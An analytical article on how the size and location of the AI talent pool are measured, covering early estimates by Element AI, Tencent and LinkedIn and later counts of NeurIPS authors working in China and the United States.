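# The size and location of the AI talent pool as a measure of research capacity

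## Why people who can do AI research are counted

The AI talent pool is the group of people with skills in artificial intelligence, though the definition varies with who is counting. Governments, companies, economists and philanthropic funders estimate its size and record where its members work. They do this partly to learn whether employers will find enough trained staff, but many also use the figures to measure how much AI research a country, a company or a field can do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observes that researchers use the AI workforce "to gauge national capacity".

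A figure for the size of the talent pool is useful only if readers know who it counts. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, gives the number of doctorates US universities awarded in 2022 as 205 in a field labelled "artificial intelligence" and 1,484 in computer science. The report treats 154 fields of study as relevant to AI, including chemical engineering, because chip factories need chemical engineers.

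### What the number stands in for

Research capacity is how much useful research a country, company or field could produce in a given period. Outsiders see only what people did produce, which also depends on what their employers asked for and allowed them to publish. Even finished research is hard to measure. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for statistics on research and development (R&D), results may take a long time to appear, and may appear in other places and benefit people other than those who did the work. They also depend on further inputs that the researchers do not control. Statisticians can directly measure only what the OECD calls "very partial outputs".

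Analysts cannot measure research capacity directly, so they use a proxy, usually one of the inputs to research. For AI, the usual inputs are people, computing power, data and money. People are a large one. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29 to 49 percent of total costs at companies that train the most capable models. When CSET surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, more of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by computing power. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that its more than 500 participants worried more about talent and data than about access to computing power. Those answers predate the present scale of AI training, and the heaviest users of computing power in the CSET survey were already the most worried about getting enough of it.

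People are also easier to count than the other inputs. They sign papers, keep online profiles and appear on staff pages, while companies need not disclose how many chips they run or what data they hold. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, calls talent "a quantifiable input" and the contest between American and Chinese models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Researchers live in one country at a time, even though anyone can download their papers and openly released models, so counting them helps a government compare its position with another country's.

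Training researchers also takes time. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, US job postings for AI software work grew by 31.7 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, while doctorates relevant to that work grew by 2.9 percent a year. This suggests that universities respond slowly, and that a country short of researchers this year will probably be short next year unless it finds them elsewhere. The gap does not measure the size of a shortage, because job postings and doctorates are not directly comparable.

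Recruiting AI researchers from abroad depends on policy, and this may be the main reason governments like these counts. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by the think tank MacroPolo, estimates the effects of several policy changes. In one case, the United States withdraws the visas and immigration status of every top-tier AI researcher from China. It would lose 29 percent of its top-tier AI researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. The calculation assumes that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree. This makes it an upper limit on China's gain, since some would surely move to Canada or Europe instead.

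How well the levers work is less certain. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025), from a European think tank, cites research in which countries with points-based immigration systems attracted 1.5 times as many highly skilled migrants as countries that admit migrants based on employer demand. This is a correlation, and the countries with points systems may be attractive for other reasons. Interface's *Talent in talent out* reports that the share of Chinese-trained people is falling in several major AI hubs abroad, apparently because Beijing's efforts to bring them home are working. But China's special visas and research grants have done little to attract foreigners, according to a study covered in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026).

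Arguments about migration often confuse a stock, the number of people in a place at one time, with a flow, the number who enter or leave over a period. The Council of Economic Advisers lists three flows that change a country's stock of AI talent: people finish their training, people migrate, and people with the right background switch into or out of AI work. Suppose one country has 10,000 researchers and loses a net 300 a year, while its rival has 6,000 and gains 300 a year. The flows favor the rival, but at those rates the first country would still have more researchers for over six years.

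### From a name on a list to a piece of research

Using a headcount to measure research capacity assumes that the people counted have the skill to do research, spend time on it, do it well, have the resources they need, and produce results. Each of these assumptions is false for some of them.

Research talent means people who can produce new AI methods or findings, a narrower group than people with "AI skills". Practitioners build, adapt or deploy AI systems using existing methods. The OECD draws a related line for science in general, between researchers, "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge", and technicians, who normally work under researchers' supervision. AI practitioners are not technicians in that sense, since many are senior, run their own projects and earn more than most academics, but their work adds little to what the field knows. People who use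 AI tools in some other job, or whose jobs AI may change, are even further from research, and CSET complains that common methods lump both groups together with the people who build AI systems.

Job titles are a poor guide to who does AI work. Interface gives the example of a software engineer who spends 80 percent of her time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming. When Interface sorted samples of profiles from 31 countries into three levels, the most specialised level made up 27 percent of the AI talent pool in South Korea and a smaller share in every other country. Even that level includes people who apply advanced methods but do not develop new ones.

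Statisticians measure time spent on research in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The OECD defines FTE as the hours actually spent on R&D in a period divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Two researchers who each give half their time make one FTE, and nobody can count for more than one. The OECD asks for headcounts as well as FTEs because research is a side activity for many of the people who do it. Leaving them all out makes the total too low, and counting each as a whole researcher makes it too high. A headcount can also include the same professor twice, once at the university and once at the company she advises. The OECD therefore prefers FTEs for comparing countries, as does the United Nations, which tracks researchers in FTE per million inhabitants as one of its development indicators. That indicator includes research of every kind and, according to UNESCO's *Goal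 9*, covers over 120 countries, though the surveys behind it are expensive and do not always reach businesses. Counts of people in AI are nearly always headcounts, since author lists and online profiles don't show how people divide their working time.

The table follows two invented companies, each of which lists 100 "AI staff".

| Link in the chain | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 100 people | 100 people |
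| Have the skill to do research | 30 people | 50 people |
| Time they spend on research | 40%, so 12 FTE | 80%, so 40 FTE |
| Do it well | half, so 6 FTE | three-quarters, so 30 FTE |
| Have the computing power and data they need | two-thirds, so 4 FTE | four-fifths, so 24 FTE |
| Produce a usable result within the year | half, so 2 FTE | half, so 12 FTE |

None of the assumptions is extreme, and the companies differ by a factor of two only in the third row. But the differences multiply, so B has six times A's effective research effort with the same headcount. If A now gives 50 salespeople a job title with "AI" in it, its headcount rises by half, but its effective research effort in the last row stays at 2.

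The same arithmetic shows when a headcount does work. Write *N* for the number of people on the list and *s* for the share of their effort that survives the whole chain, 0.02 for A and 0.12 for B. Effective research effort is *N* × *s*, and the comparison between two places is

(*N*₁ / *N*₂) × (*s*₁ / *s*₂).

If *s* is about the same in both places, the second fraction is close to 1 and the headcounts alone give the right ratio, even if each badly overstates the number of real researchers. Comparing headcounts this way requires some reason to think that the two groups are alike in everything the count leaves out, which is easier to believe of one university in two successive years than of the United States and China.

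The table treats an hour from one good researcher as equal to an hour from another, but the OECD describes R&D, in statistical terms, as "a rare, highly skewed often non-continuous event". A handful of people may account for most of the last row. The table also has no line for AI agents, which now do part of the research, and does not allow for the use of computing power in place of people.

A count of people who can do AI research cannot by itself show how much capacity there is for capabilities research or for safety research, because the two draw on largely the same skills. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from these systems. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous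 abilities.

### A real list of three million

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, applied something like this chain to actual companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study, hoping to find unused capacity for AI safety work in consulting firms. The team found 403 firms that offered machine learning services, with 3.27 million employees in total, and used keyword searches and language models to sort employees' LinkedIn profiles. To qualify, a person had to be able to build and train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and follow new research papers. The instructions to the language models ruled out most data scientists, people who maintain existing systems, and people who mainly use or fine-tune models built by others. The central estimate was 1,121 people, about one employee in 2,900, with an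 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165.

That interval is wide, and the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how rare qualified people are. On a test set, the sorting method wrongly accepted about 7 percent of people who did not qualify. Taken at face value, that error rate would produce some 240,000 false positives among three million employees. The researchers correctly accounted for this by building in a prior estimate that one in a thousand people qualify at the largest firms and one in a hundred at firms with 1,000 to 10,000 staff. As a check, they ran the method on OpenAI, where three language models accepted 397, 454 and 845 of about 6,500 profiles. After the statistical adjustment, the estimate was 96. For Anthropic, where they had only keyword counts, the estimate was 9 out of 2,000, which they call implausibly low.

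Schons and colleagues also gave a three-day trial to eight firms that had already passed an application round. Each firm had to implement a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Three earned a recommendation for safety work, two earned a conditional one, and three earned none. Even the very competent firms preferred to have an outside senior researcher set the direction. So the 1,121 people could probably carry out a research project, but it is unclear how many of them would think of one worth doing.

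### Where the names come from

Counts of AI people rest on four kinds of evidence.

- Publications show who has actually done research, but they miss people whose employers keep results secret.
- Job postings show which skills employers want, but, as CSET points out, companies fill some jobs without advertising them and advertise others that they never mean to fill.
- Online profiles cover far more people than author lists do, but people write their own, and *LinkedIn data*, a note on the OECD's AI site, warns that results depend on how many of a country's workers use the service.
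- Staff lists tie people to a particular organisation, but they cover only the organisations that the compiler knew to look for, and seldom show what each person works on.

How much these blind spots matter depends on whom the count is meant to capture, which specialists also disagree about. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a debate between those who want countries to train a large workforce of AI engineers and those who would rather attract a small number of elite researchers. MacroPolo took no side, but counted the elite because it assumed they were the most likely to produce breakthroughs. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* counts anyone with the skills to "actively develop and maintain AI systems", a far larger group. Both groups are reasonable to count, and a country could easily rank high on one count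 and low on the other.

Interpreting any of these figures therefore requires knowing who was counted and what conclusion was drawn from the count. In September 2026, The Information covered the study by Ma and Yang under the headline *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Ma and Yang counted researchers with papers accepted in 2025 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual machine learning conference. Of these researchers, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. The headline's conclusion about each country's top talent as a whole follows only if the best researchers in both countries are about equally likely to publish at NeurIPS, including those at companies that don't publish their best work.

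## The first worldwide estimates, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, a few companies published the first estimates of how many people in the world could do AI work. The 2017 estimates alone range from fewer than 10,000 to 1.9 million. All of them are long out of date, but their methods are simple enough to analyze. Element AI of Montreal published three successive reports and changed what it counted each time.

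### Ten thousand people, or three hundred thousand

The smallest estimate, which became the best known, came from the company Element AI. In October 2017 the New York Times, citing Element AI, reported that fewer than 10,000 people had "the skills necessary to tackle serious artificial intelligence research". The company did not explain the figure until February 2018. *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a Bloomberg story reprinted by IndustryWeek, reported that it was a rough estimate, based only on a search for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years.

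By then other writers had stretched the definition. The Verge, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, wrote of 10,000 people able to lead serious new AI projects, which is a different skill. Edell (2018), in *There are only 10K people in the world with these skill sets*, described a skill set essential to business and technology, and understated the share of the world's population that has it by a factor of 100. The recruitment firm Boyden used the number in an article about lavish pay. Roca (2019), in *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members*, notes that the European Commission's in-house think tank relied on the 10,000 figure in a strategy paper of March 2018, a month after Element AI had replaced it.

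The rival figure came from China in December 2017. *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* ("2017 Global AI Talent White Paper"), by the internet company Tencent's research institute and the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin, put the world's AI talent at 300,000 people, about 200,000 in industry and 100,000 at universities. Chen reported in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* that the two organisations thought fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research. The Verge called the totals "unavoidably speculative" and found little detail on how Tencent had reached them.

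In the CSET report *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) compared the early estimates and concluded that they described different groups of people. Tencent's estimate seemed to include people with only basic machine learning skills, or even just software skills, while Element AI tried to count those who could contribute to the cutting edge. LinkedIn's count was even looser. It found 1.9 million AI professionals in 2017, 850,000 of them in the United States and 50,000 in China, according to *中国人工智能人才缺口超500万 供求比例仅为1比10* (2017), a news item on the language-learning site Kekenet.

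All three numbers appeared in stories about scarcity. Tencent compared its 300,000 with an industry need "in the millions". The item on LinkedIn's count included a claim that China alone was short of more than five million AI professionals. The supply estimates differ by a factor of 190, so the shared conclusion that talent was scarce probably doesn't rest on them. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite better evidence of a shortage at the time: high salaries, and figures from the job site Indeed showing that AI postings more than doubled between 2015 and 2018 while searches for such jobs grew slowly.

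### Who gained from scarcity

Element AI had a commercial reason to tell customers that experts were hard to find. It sold AI products and services, although The New York Times had called it an independent lab. According to Vara (2018), in *Can This Startup Break Big Tech’s Hold on A.I.?*, its co-founder and chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, planned to build AI for organisations that could not afford their own teams, and to pay university researchers to work for the company a few hours a month while they kept their academic posts. The quality of those researchers was to be its main selling point. By 2018 it was pursuing the world's 2,000 largest companies instead, but still selling expertise they were supposed to lack.

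IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI had an incentive to exaggerate the shortage, because customers who think that only Google or Facebook can hire top experts are more likely to buy from a specialist. Gagné replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more people, and that the shortage was holding back Element AI's own growth. Both motives are plausible. In the company's favour, it disclosed its search terms and the bias in its sources, and its headline figure rose with every report, which made experts look less scarce. The larger Chinese estimate also came from interested parties. A recruitment site had helped to write it, and Tencent was an investor in Element AI.

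### A search of LinkedIn

Element AI's first full report, in February 2018, raised the estimate from 10,000 to 22,064 people. The company searched LinkedIn for people with PhDs whose profiles mentioned AI and a specific field, such as deep learning, computer vision or robotics, and who had experience with the programming language Python or the machine learning tools TensorFlow or Theano. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* adds that 3,074 of the 22,064 were looking for work. A stricter search for more specialised tools, meant to exclude people who used "AI" as a buzzword, found 6,138.

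Accounts of the date filter differ. According to IndustryWeek, the search covered people who had earned their PhDs since 2015, while BetaKit says it covered those who had earned them by 2015, so that they would have some work experience. The first version would have excluded Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Element AI's founders. The second makes more sense but is harder to reconcile with IndustryWeek's report that the total rose to as many as 90,000 when Element AI dropped the date filter. Two or three more years of graduates could hardly have quadrupled the count, so if BetaKit is right, the wider search must have relaxed some other condition too, perhaps the PhD requirement. In either case, loosening the filters added as many as 68,000 people.

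The choice of LinkedIn also affected the ranking of countries. The United States came first with 9,010 people, the United Kingdom second with 1,861 and Canada third with 1,154. FactorDaily, an Indian news site, used India's tenth place, with 386 people, to show how few top researchers the country had. China ranked just above India with 413, behind Spain with 606.

Element AI's LinkedIn search found more AI researchers in Spain than in China, which few people who knew the field would have believed. The search counted only people who had a LinkedIn account, kept it up to date, and described their work in the terms Element AI was looking for. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 qualified people. In the first, 80 percent have profiles and three-quarters of those use the right terms, so the search finds 600. In the second, 20 percent have profiles and half of those use the right terms, so it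 finds 100. The first country then appears to have six times as many specialists as the second.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021), part of an annual survey of the field, covers countries where LinkedIn reaches at least 40 percent of the workforce, but also includes China and India, where LinkedIn reaches less. Language is another problem. Roca, who worked at Microsoft and LinkedIn, found that the site's standard categories worked best for profiles in English, and he had to use machine translation for much of the rest. His study covered 44 countries and left out mainland China.

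The 2019 report provides a rough check on the 2018 profile search, because Element AI also counted authors at leading AI conferences that year. According to Analytics India Magazine, it found 10,295 in the United States, 2,525 in China and 1,457 in the United Kingdom. The United States had 22 times as many people as China in the profile search, but only about 4 times as many authors. China had less than a quarter as many people as the United Kingdom in the profile search, but 1.7 times as many authors. The profile search counted PhD holders, who are a different group from authors, but no real change in a single year could explain a reversal that large.

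Conference authors were also a skewed sample. VentureBeat (2019) reported Element AI's warning that every conference it used was held in English, and that the count omitted research published by private labs and independent researchers. In late 2018 Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company, searched the open web instead and found over 700,000 people with machine learning skills. That was more than twice Tencent's total, although Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* explains that Diffbot was looking for a narrower specialism than AI as a whole. Its coverage of China was also poor, because much of the Chinese internet is closed to outsiders. In September 2019 Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced a credible estimate of China's AI workforce.

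### Twentyfold growth on paper

Element AI's total rose by a factor of 21.7, from 22,064 in the 2018 report to 477,956 in the 2020 report. The figures for the United States and Canada show that the two reports have little in common.

| Report | People counted | World | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | LinkedIn profiles with a PhD, AI terms and coding tools | 22,064 | 9,010 | 1,154 |
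| 2019 | Self-identified AI specialists online | 36,524 | not compared here | not compared here |
| 2019 | Authors at 21 conferences | 22,400 | 10,295 | 815 |
| 2020 | Profiles in research, engineering and product roles | 477,956 | 1,600 (researchers only) | 367 (researchers only) |

The increase from 2018 to 2019 is the easiest to defend. Element AI (2019) reported 36,524 specialists, up 66 percent, which Gagné attributed to public and private investment in AI. Some of that growth was probably real. But a count of profiles also rises when people who already do the work join LinkedIn or add new terms to their profiles, and Roca warns that some members list fashionable skills they have never used. Keyword searches also pick up recruiters, sales staff and public speakers, although a PhD requirement would exclude many of them.

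Element AI counted about 5,400 people publishing and presenting at three conferences in its 2018 report, and 22,400 at 21 conferences in its 2019 report, four times as many. It also reported that the number of authors grew by 19 percent between 2017 and 2018, which implies that the 21 conferences had about 18,800 authors in 2017. Adding conferences therefore multiplied the count by about 3.5, and growth multiplied it by 1.19.

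The biggest jump came when Element AI (2020) added three kinds of job to the pool: machine learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture. Gagné explained that these roles were critical to getting AI from the lab into products. They were also closer to what the company then sold, which included advice and tools for using AI. The team also switched from conferences to arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers, often before publication. ArXiv contains more applied work than the conferences.

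BetaKit's *Canada punches above its weight with AI researchers* reports that 61 percent of the 477,956 people worked on turning AI into products, 38 percent in engineering and 1 percent, or about 4,800 people, in research. Neither the total nor the research figure is comparable with the 22,064 of 2018, so they don't show that the talent pool grew twentyfold or that the world lost nearly four-fifths of its AI researchers. For example, a PhD who built models for a bank could be in the 2018 total and would probably fall under engineering in 2020. The only comparison with the previous year that BetaKit reports for researchers is for Canada, where it shows a fall of 1.3 percent.

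Growth could explain only part of the twentyfold rise between the first search and the last, which were about two and a half years apart. If the true population had grown by 19 percent a year, as the number of conference authors did, it would have ended up 1.5 times as large. At 66 percent a year, the rate for profiles, it would have been 3.5 times as large. The total ended up 21.7 times as large, so the changes in definition must have multiplied it by between 6 and 14. The true factor is probably nearer 14, because the lower figure assumes that the whole 66 percent was real growth and that it continued into 2020, when demand for AI staff fell during the pandemic.

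Newspapers and officials mostly used the reports to rank countries. The Canadian government's *Analysis from a Canadian Perspective* cites them on how often researchers move abroad and on Canada's standing in influential research. Better sources now exist for each purpose. MacroPolo's tracker and Ma and Yang's study follow a defined group of conference authors. Interface covers the wider workforce, using a dataset that included 616 million people by September 2025. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, try to count only the people who build AI systems.

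## Where NeurIPS authors come from and where they work

The best-known comparison of American and Chinese AI talent counts NeurIPS authors instead of searching online profiles. MacroPolo traced samples of authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the project. Its September 2026 edition covers the 2025 conference. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent.

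### From an author list to a national share

MacroPolo's method has four steps:

1. Take the papers that NeurIPS accepted in a given year.
2. Draw a random sample of those papers and list everyone who signed them.
3. Find out where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and works now.
4. Divide the number of authors in each country by the total.

MacroPolo sampled 175 of 1,428 papers from 2019, with 675 authors, and 186 of 2,671 papers from 2022, with 867 authors. Its staff looked people up on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. When an author listed two employers, they used the one in the email address on the paper. They counted graduate students under the country where they were studying.

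MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For a random sample of size *n*, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* points. That comes to 7.2 for 186 papers and 3.3 for 867 authors, so MacroPolo evidently used the number of papers. This was the cautious choice because coauthors often work in the same building. A paper with six authors from Tsinghua University adds six people to China's total but is closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Figures for small subgroups are much less certain. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an earlier study of the 2018 conference, reported how many US-trained Chinese researchers stayed at American institutions, but that figure was based on 14 people and had a margin of 22 points.

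The country where someone works can also be defined by the location of the office or by the employer's headquarters. A researcher at Tencent's American office works in the United States for a Chinese company, and MacroPolo recorded both countries. The forerunner used headquarters, so it counted a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. The MacroPolo report on the 2019 conference used headquarters to identify US institutions when reporting their researchers' origins, and physical location when reporting where Chinese graduates had ended up. Comparisons between editions can mix the two rules, which may shift a share by a few percentage points.

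Carnegie China kept the basic steps but gathered its data differently. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors, too many to look up by hand. The data came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools helped process the records, and people checked the results. This yielded complete histories for 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of the total.

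A sample of that size has almost no chance error, but it is not random because it consists of people who filled in the form. If doctoral students in Beijing list their first degrees more reliably than senior engineers in California, the sample overstates China's share, and a larger sample collected the same way would not correct this. Among the authors Carnegie traced, 660 more worked in China than in the United States. A US lead of just over 4 percentage points among the 15,397 people it did not trace would cancel out that difference.

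### First degrees and nationality

These counts treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin, so someone who left Shanghai at 18 to study at Berkeley counts as American, and a Malaysian who took a first degree at Tsinghua counts as Chinese. The exception is the 2018 forerunner, which used the location of an author's high school where MacroPolo could find it and the first degree otherwise. MacroPolo called both measures imperfect and warned that some Chinese-born researchers would count as Americans.

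There are good reasons to classify researchers by the country of their first degree. Researchers list their degrees in public but seldom list their citizenship, and a first degree doesn't change when its holder moves or naturalises. It also shows which country's universities taught the person, which governments care about. But it can't show nationality. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes 42 percent of the 2022 authors as foreign nationals working in a different country, but MacroPolo had recorded only that they worked outside the country of their first degree. Some of them had surely become citizens of the country they worked in.

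Assigning researchers to the country of their undergraduate degree also affects retention rates, the share of researchers originating in a country who work there now. The Carnegie Endowment puts the US rate at 89 percent, the highest of any place it reports. An Indian who went to MIT at 18 and now works at Google in the US counts as an American who stayed. The US rate therefore partly measures how well the country keeps immigrants who arrived as undergraduates. Chinese universities probably teach fewer foreign undergraduates who go on to AI research, so China's rate is closer to the share of its own nationals who stay.

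### How far China's share has risen

The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* also analyzes the 2025 conference. In 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors, a smaller sample than Carnegie's but closer to random. The table compares the results, in percent.

| Count and conference year | Authors traced | Work in China | Work in US | First degree in China | First degree in US | Chinese retention |
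|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 | 11 | 59 | 29 | 20 | 34 |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 | 28 | 42 | 47 | about 18 | 58 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | about 3,150 | 27 | 46 | 46 | 20 | 57 |
| The Economist, 2025 | almost 4,000 | 37 | 32 | 51 | 12 | 68 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 | 41 | 34 | 57 | 13 | 69 |

The table has two rows for 2022 because Carnegie's figures for that year differ from MacroPolo's. Carnegie evidently recalculated them from a larger sample. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give MacroPolo's shares as 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China. The Information reports Carnegie's as 46.4 and 27.1 percent. Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) ("Top AI talent chooses China over the US, South Korea fourth") counts 1,460 people with Chinese first degrees in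 Carnegie's 2022 sample. They made up 46.3 percent of it, which implies a total of about 3,150 authors, compared with MacroPolo's 867.

The two baselines are consistent, since a difference of four points is within MacroPolo's margin of error. They are closer on origins, with MacroPolo reporting 47 percent from China and, according to OODA Loop, about 18 percent from the United States. But the choice of baseline changes the size of the reversal. Starting from MacroPolo's figures, a US lead of 14 points became a Chinese lead of 6, a swing of 20 points, compared with 26 points starting from Carnegie's.

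Carnegie and The Economist report almost identical retention for 2025 but differ on origin. The six-point gap is larger than chance should produce, because a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about 4 points. Carnegie reports higher shares than The Economist for both China and the United States, by both origin and workplace. This may be because authors from the rest of the world were less likely to have complete OpenReview histories and so dropped out of Carnegie's sample more often.

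The Economist also published a count by country that avoids the problem of incomplete histories, with 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States. The total for all countries is 5,763, very close to the number of accepted papers, which is consistent with counting one lead author per paper. The ratio of China to the United States is 1.19, the same as in Carnegie's shares, so China's lead at NeurIPS probably does not result from which people filled in a form. But this match does not show whether NeurIPS authors represent each country's best researchers, because everyone counted published at the same conference.

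Two changes produced China's rise, and they contributed about equally. The share of all authors who were trained in China and work there is

(share with a first degree in China) × (share of those who work in China).

In Carnegie's figures, 46.3 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2022 had a first degree from China, and 56.6 percent of those worked there, so 26 percent of all authors had both studied and worked in China. In 2025 the two shares were 57.4 and 68.7 percent, which gives 39 percent. People who work in China without a Chinese first degree add only about a percentage point to the country's share of authors. If either share had changed alone, the result would have been 32 percent, so a government that looked only at how many graduates leave China would miss about half of the change.

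A country's share of authors can fall while its number of authors grows. NeurIPS 2022 had at most about 12,500 authors, judging by its number of papers and the average number of authors per paper in MacroPolo's sample. If Carnegie's shares hold for all authors, the number working in the United States rose by at least half between 2022 and 2025, from no more than 5,800 to about 8,800. The number working in China at least tripled, from no more than 3,400 to about 10,400.

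The Economist extends the trend and suggests that researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America two to one by 2028. This roughly matches the recent figures if the ratio keeps doubling every three years, as it did from 2022 to 2025 in Carnegie's data. At that rate, it would reach nearly five to one by 2031. The ratio will probably grow more slowly, because half of the recent rise came from retention, which is already at 69 percent and cannot exceed 100.

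Carnegie's sample has fewer people working elsewhere, with 706 in continental Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the United Kingdom and 271 in Singapore. It has 13 times as many people in China as in the United Kingdom. China was already ahead in Element AI's count of conference authors in 2019, though City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* presented The Economist's findings as a story about Britain. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its graduates and Europe 60 percent. India's share of first degrees fell from 6.2 to 4 percent between 2022 and 2025. According to MacroPolo, a fifth of Indian-trained authors worked in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019.

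Rankings of institutions depend more on the method. Carnegie's ranking puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second, the South Korean university KAIST third and Google seventh, down from first in 2022. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every accepted paper for a project called AI World, and KrASIA reports that it ranked Tsinghua first and Google second. Both rankings put Chinese universities near the top, but Google's fall to seventh in Carnegie's may partly reflect how many of its staff had complete career histories online.

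A website that presents itself as an archive of MacroPolo puts Chinese retention at 11 percent. The press has repeated the site's figures, but the 11 percent matches none of the three editions and is unreliable.

### What the "net gain" measures

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American "net gain" for 2025 was 2,145 researchers, and China's net loss was 1,729. Herald Economy's numbers show that the American figure does not mean that 2,145 more researchers moved to the United States during the year than left it.

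Of the 3,514 people in Carnegie's sample who worked in the United States, 2,300 had taken their first degrees in other countries and 1,214 had American first degrees. Another 155 people with American first degrees worked abroad, so 1,369 people in the sample originated in the United States. The "net gain" is 3,514 − 1,369 = 2,145. The same subtraction for China gives 4,174 − 5,903 = −1,729, which matches the published loss.

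The figure compares two stocks, the people who work in a country and the people who took their first degrees there. A professor who moved from Beijing to Boston in 1998 adds one to the American gain for 2025, as does a student who arrived in August of that year. The figure would have been almost the same if nobody had crossed a border during 2025. It also depends on the size of the sample. If Carnegie had traced all 25,677 authors and found the same proportions, it would have reported a gain of about 5,360. The figure is not comparable with the AI Index's count of researchers moving to the United States, which is meant to measure a yearly flow.

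In 2022 the United States employed 46.4 percent of authors in the sample, but only 19.8 percent had taken their first degrees there, a surplus of 27 percentage points. By 2025 the surplus had fallen to 21 points. China employed a smaller share of authors than it had trained, and this deficit narrowed from 19 points to 17 over the same period. The United States still relies heavily on people who took their first degrees elsewhere, but somewhat less than it did in 2022.

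Another of Carnegie's headline figures has the same problem. Its "balance of talent flows" is the ratio of Chinese-trained researchers in the United States to American-trained researchers in China, given as 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, says in its summary that the researchers in China "made the opposite journey", but they did not necessarily move in 2025.

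The fall from 46 to 30 is also much weaker evidence than it looks. About 464 people in the 2022 sample had Chinese first degrees and worked in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies that only ten had gone the other way. If 15 had, the ratio would have been 31 to 1, and chance could easily produce a difference of five people.

### Most Chinese researchers in America stayed

Tracking the same people over time shows more directly whether they leave. In 2025, Sheehan, who had worked on the first MacroPolo tracker, and Zhuang followed up on the 675 authors in it. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to institutions in other countries.

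With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent, and even the lower figure would rule out a mass return. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who went to China included some very influential people. Two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. A few people may account for most research results, so a country that loses ten of 100 researchers can lose more than a tenth of the group's research capacity.

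A stay rate of 87 percent is compatible with the rapid rise in China's share because the two results concern mostly different people. NeurIPS 2019 had at most about 5,500 authors, of whom some 800 would have been Chinese-trained researchers at US institutions. If a tenth of them moved to China, that would be about 80 people. Over the same period, the number of NeurIPS authors in China rose from roughly 600 to more than 10,000. Those 80 would account for less than one percent of the increase, even if they all still publish at NeurIPS.

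The rest came largely from people who were not in the 2019 sample. Many were still students at the time, and many never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang similarly concluded from the 2022 data that the United States was keeping the Chinese researchers it already had but seemed to be attracting fewer new ones. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese graduates now find AI jobs at home more easily and that tighter visa rules make it harder to go to America. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of where people work is not enough to tell them apart.

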